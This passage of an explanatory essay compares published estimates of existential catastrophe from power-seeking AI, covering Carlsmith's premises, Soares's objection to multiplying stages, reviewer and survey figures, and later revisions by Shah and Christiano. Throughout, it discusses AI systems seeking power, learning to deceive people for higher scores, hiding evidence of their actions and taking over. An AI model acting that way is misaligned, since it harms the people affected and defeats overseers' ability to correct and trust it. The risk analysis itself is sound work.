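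When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the resulting probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 he had raised it above 10. He also saw two general reasons why the estimate might be too high. Very specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. On the other hand, his six premises did not cover every possible disaster, and he thought it would be reasonable to add a percentage point or two for the power-seeking disasters they left out.

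### Does multiplying stages bias the answer?

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's total of 5 per cent was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the chance of catastrophe at 77 per cent or higher and also objected to the method. He argued that people like to appear reasonably uncertain about each step of an argument. If they give every step 50 per cent, a three-step argument yields 12.5 per cent and a six-step argument about 1.6 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it was mostly a product of the format. Yudkowsky had named this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

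Part of the problem is that people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be treacherous or manageable, and each of six things has a 95 per cent chance of going wrong if it is treacherous and a 5 per cent chance if it is manageable. Before anything happens, each has a 50 per cent chance of going wrong, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6 per cent. But one failure would be strong evidence that AI is treacherous, and should raise the chance of the next failure to about 90 per cent. The correct chance that all six go wrong is about 37 per cent.

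The format can also hide other ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there was little money in it. In either case, one of Carlsmith's premises would be false, but a catastrophe could still happen.

Carlsmith had warned about both problems in his report. He replied to Soares that some predictions do need many separate things to happen. Anyone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are independent. He thought, for example, that the technical difficulty of alignment had little to do with when AI would arrive or how well society would respond. He also doubted that the routes outside his premises made up anything close to half of the risk.

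But he conceded that $1 trillion of damage and the disempowerment of humanity might be more closely linked than his figures implied, and said he had been considering changing his estimate for premise 5. Raising it from 40 to 60 per cent would increase the total to 7.7 per cent.

His report also has a three-premise version. He gave a 65 per cent chance that APS systems would arrive, 35 per cent that making them safe would be difficult, and 20 per cent that a catastrophe would follow if both were true, which again comes to about 5 per cent. As he acknowledged, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He later condensed the report into an essay, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*.

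Soares wanted a different check, one that lists what must go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. If they had an even chance of surviving when at least one was missing, their overall chance would be about 61 per cent. The example shows that the choice of format can favour either side, and that a list of requirements needs evidence that each one is necessary.

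Soares gave Carlsmith's three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He then went quickly through the six premises and got about 69 per cent. The extra stages therefore lowered his estimate by about 8 points, while he and Carlsmith differed by more than 70 points on the same three-premise argument. Under-updating may have made Carlsmith's estimate somewhat too low, but most of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI and society.

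### What Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about

One of those beliefs is about how much time people will have. Soares thought that even if alignment was not extraordinarily hard, catastrophe would follow if solving it took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable AI and the first careless release of one, which he expected to be short. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones that they would learn something useful. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AIs would simply do what their training rewarded, without developing hidden aims.

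They disagreed even more about warnings. Soares thought that an AI able to cause $1 trillion of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so intermediate disasters would be rare. He expected people to waste the warning if one happened. Covid-19 had cost the world trillions, yet he saw little sign that governments would stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked strong reactions. He thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres.

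The incidents of 2026 give some support to both Carlsmith and Soares. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are the kind of correction Carlsmith described, but OpenAI had another lapse a few weeks later, much as Soares would have expected. The incidents all did far less damage than premise 4 requires, so they are weak evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster on that scale.

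## Did the critiques change researchers' estimates of catastrophe?

The critiques help explain why some researchers gave low estimates of catastrophe, but there is little evidence that they lowered anyone's estimate by much. Hardly anyone gave a probability for the same event both before and after the criticism. Carlsmith, who estimated the same event twice, raised his estimate.

The table lists estimates by three people whose arguments run through the whole debate. Only Carlsmith's two figures are directly comparable.

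| Date | Who | Estimate | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Shah | About 10% | AI causes human extinction by working against people, if longtermists make no extra effort to prevent it; no end date |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| 2021 | Christiano | 10–20% | Expected loss in the value of the future from failure to align AI, which is not a probability of catastrophe; no end date |
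| December 2021 | Shah | About 4% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's six premises |
| May 2022 | Carlsmith | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| September 2026 | Christiano | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year and within three |
| November 2026 | Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

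### What Shah's 90 per cent meant

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed several researchers, partly to collect reasons for thinking that AI would be safe by default. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the interviewers asked how likely things were to go well without additional safety research "by us". Shah said 80 to 90 per cent, then settled on 90. The summary published with the interview describes a narrower outcome, in which AI doesn't cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who prioritise the very long-run future) do nothing extra. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large. Shah later said that he might have answered 80 or 95 per cent at another time of day, though probably not 70 or 99.

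Two years later Shah put his own probabilities into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's estimates. He reported in The Alignment Newsletter (2021) that they gave 3 per cent, which he raised to about 4 because he thought he had underestimated premise 4, on major damage. This figure and his earlier 10 per cent measure different things, so the drop doesn't by itself show that he had become more optimistic. The later estimate stops at 2070, covers a single route to catastrophe and allows for whatever safety work people do in the meantime. Shah called the gap between his 4 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 tiny compared with the uncertainty.

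A low estimate of catastrophe can also imply surprising confidence that it won't happen. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that Carlsmith's 5 per cent amounted to 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster would happen before 2070. Shah had felt the same difficulty in his interview, saying that 90 per cent seemed far too confident about a future nobody can predict but still felt closer to his view than a lower number.

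AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, an economist who since 2008 had argued against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden jump. According to Shah's summary, Christiano found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's arguments plausible but not extremely strong evidence, and this greater uncertainty was enough to make him much more optimistic than its researchers. Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave reasons for working on safety that do not depend on a high probability of disaster. He argued in *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that AI researchers were paying too little attention to reliability and that some technical problems might appear with little warning.

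Newspaper lists of such estimates mix figures for different events even more freely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) places an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade near his chief executive's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The two men could hold the same view of the future, because things could go that badly without everyone dying.

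### Twelve reviewers of one argument

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are easier to compare, because nearly all the reviewers estimated the probability of the same event by the same date. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked people with a range of views to comment on his draft. He published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added two more, by Eli Lifland in 2022 and Ben Levinstein in 2023.

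The right-hand column below shows the premise on which each reviewer differed from Carlsmith by the largest factor, because that difference changes the overall probability most. Each entry gives the reviewer's figure first, then Carlsmith's.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Largest difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | More than 77% | Catastrophe follows if the systems arrive and are hard to make safe: 95%, against 20% |
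| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Major damage grows into permanent disempowerment: 95%, against 40% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Major damage grows into permanent disempowerment: 80%, against 40% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Safe systems are much harder to build: 65%, against 40% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Safe systems are much harder to build: 70%, against 40% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Power-seeking causes major damage: 40%, against 65% |
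| David Wallace | 2% | The systems are possible by 2070: 10%, against 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Power-seeking causes major damage: 10%, against 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | The systems are possible by 2070: 25%, against 65% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Safe systems are much harder to build: 15%, against 40% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Less than 0.001% | Disempowerment is a catastrophe: far below 0.1%, against 95%, though the reviewer may have misread this premise |
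| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Safe systems are much harder to build: 0.1%, against 40% |

The highest overall estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3 per cent, but high estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the mean to about 17 per cent. An article could therefore accurately report that the reviewers were less worried than Carlsmith if it used the median, or more than three times as worried if it used the mean.

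Some reviewers' totals are a poor guide to what they thought of the argument. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would be able to build the systems by 2070. If that were certain, his other figures would imply a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, more than twice the 7.9 per cent that Carlsmith's figures give on the same assumption. Garfinkel's total would rise only to about 1.4 per cent. News of fast progress in AI should therefore worry Wallace much more than Garfinkel. Wallace also suspected that nobody could build such systems without first understanding how their goals work. If someone did, he would have reason to think the systems more dangerous than his figures suggest.

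Some reviewers criticised Carlsmith's report heavily and still ended up more worried than he was. Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted the report to say more about several reassuring points, such as the advantages humans have besides intelligence and the help that well-aligned AIs might give them. Levinstein's overall estimate of the risk was still more than double Carlsmith's. Nanda thought the report treated the people who release AI systems as too rational and paid too little attention to their biases. Lifland, a forecaster, objected that a list of steps towards catastrophe makes people forget how much has to go right before humanity is safe.

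Kokotajlo expected the systems by about 2030 and saw many ways the world might never get a useful warning. His six probabilities multiply to about 44 per cent, well below his overall estimate of 65 per cent. Like Soares, he distrusted multiplying the probabilities of many stages together, so he did not treat the product as his answer.

Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism were closer to Grace's. He thought people could correct faulty systems fairly easily if no single system suddenly pulled ahead. He also thought any systems they failed to correct would probably have values that were only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than human values. Tarsney, another philosopher, raised the possibility that in some cases where AI ended up in control, humans should have handed it power anyway.

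### The two surveys of 2021

A dozen reviewers' estimates may not represent the field. In June 2021, two groups published surveys of more safety researchers. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how much existential risk came from too little technical safety research, and how much from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Only 44 people (38 per cent) replied. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, those who gave an affiliation worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Bensinger's institute, and research groups in Oxford and Berkeley.

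For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent. The mean was 23 per cent because a minority gave very high estimates.

Bensinger's respondents were more worried than Clarke and colleagues', although his questions were narrower. Clarke and colleagues had asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by misuse, so their figures should have been higher. One reader thought the difference might be partly noise and partly people answering differently because they knew Bensinger was asking. Bensinger warned that people's views might also have affected whether they responded, and this could matter as much. If the 44 people who answered him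 had an average estimate of 30 per cent and the 73 who didn't had an average of 10 per cent, the average for the whole group would be about 17.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues also asked their survey respondents which kind of catastrophe was most likely. The choices included a single superintelligent system, Christiano's two stories of gradual failure, war and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very uncertain about their own answers. So by 2020 the field had no agreed picture of how AI would cause a catastrophe, which fits Adamczewski's account of arguments multiplying after 2014. But neither survey had an earlier round with the same people, so neither can show whether the critiques had made anyone less worried.

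### People who credited the arguments

Garfinkel is the clearest case of a researcher whose doubts about the arguments left him less worried. He raised objections in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and in his review of Carlsmith he also questioned instrumental convergence, the comparison with human evolution, and the idea that an AI has "objectives" in any clear sense. He thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that do not seek power.

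Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is about 13 times Garfinkel's. Garfinkel expected advanced AI later, which accounts for a factor of about two, and their disagreements about the rest of the argument account for a factor of about six. Garfinkel continued to support more work on AI safety, since a risk of 0.4 per cent is large when the possible loss is humanity's future.

Shah's 2019 estimate also depended on one of the main criticisms of the basic case, the doubt that AI would improve in a sudden jump. His biggest reason for optimism was that gradual progress would let people notice and correct faults. He said that if an AI could go from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, he would think humanity was doomed. He expected researchers to fix the underlying causes of failures, as many had started to do after finding that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He also thought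 any extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and he would be surprised if no milder case had come to light first.

Another of his reasons was that he doubted advanced AI would be a utility maximiser. He expected it to be a jumble of learned habits, with no clean division between its goal and its intelligence. But he said this mostly made him less confident in the existing arguments for danger and did not give him a positive argument for safety. How worried that leaves someone depends on what they would have believed without those arguments, and researchers differ widely on that.

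Shah's view had changed little by December 2025, when he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that every argument he had seen for expecting catastrophic misalignment had significant holes, though together they made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. For example, he agreed that training might easily teach an AI to deceive people for a higher score. But he expected training tasks to last a month at most, and an AI seeking a high score within a month has much less reason to take over the world than one with a goal for the next century. He accepted that short-term deception might grow into something more ambitious, but saw no reason to predict it.

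He did not base his optimism on how well chatbots behaved either. He had always worried about the difficulty of supervising systems more intelligent than people, and existing systems had not yet tested that. His estimate therefore rests mainly on the arguments, and good behaviour by present models should not lower it much. He gave this interview seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Two of the reviewers furthest apart also kept their positions. Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and by June 2026 he still hadn't found one he thought strong enough. Soares wrote a book with Yudkowsky called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Aaronson 2026).

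Grace concluded, without giving a number, that catastrophe is a reasonable concern but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with Soares's figure, which he gave as a minimum, but it is compatible with almost every other total above 1 per cent in the table of reviewers, including Carlsmith's. A reader could therefore accept all of Grace's objections without having to revise a moderate estimate.

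### People who credited progress

Carlsmith announced in a note added to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in May 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no reason there. Shorter timelines would not quite explain the change, because even if he had been certain that the systems would be possible by 2070, his estimate would have risen only to 7.9 per cent, or at most 9.9 per cent with his allowance for routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

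So he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one other premise, possibly because of the point he had conceded to Soares about major damage leading to disempowerment. If that played a part, criticism did change his estimate, but the critic thought him too optimistic. The inference is tentative because his original estimate was so unstable.

Christiano explained his reasons at much greater length. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. If the first year passes safely, those figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the next two, so he expected the risk to grow. He presented the numbers as his beliefs, not as the output of a precise model.

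He was concerned because AI capabilities had grown recently and alignment remained difficult. He thought AI might soon take over all of AI research, in anywhere from several months to several years. The six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also pointed out that companies train agents to maximise reward. People had long suspected on theoretical grounds that this could lead agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they had done, and he thought the recent incidents were evidence that the danger was real.

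The clearest change in Christiano's views is in how soon he thinks a catastrophe could happen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) exaggerates how calm he had been when it says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. One commenter on his statement remembered him as the main optimist among safety researchers, in contrast to Yudkowsky, but another quoted an essay from 2016 in which he was already "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble.

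That change affects the criticism that had reassured Garfinkel and Shah, because both relied on people having time to learn from small failures. Six months of extremely fast progress is much longer than the week Shah had feared, but it may still be too short for governments or companies to respond. Someone who accepted the critics' argument about gradual progress in 2019 could therefore become much more worried in 2026 without rejecting any of their reasoning.

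In lectures in November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours. He hoped people would do better, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. This estimate isn't directly comparable with his 15 per cent figure from two months earlier, because it has no three-year limit and assumes that nobody slows down.

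His new position may have affected what he published. One commenter noted that he had softened his tone because he was now a director, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Similar pressures affect the other published estimates. AI Impacts was looking for optimists, and Open Philanthropy was asking for opinions on its own employee's report. People who left AI safety because the critiques convinced them would seldom have been asked for an estimate afterwards, so the published estimates could leave out the researchers whose minds the critiques changed most.
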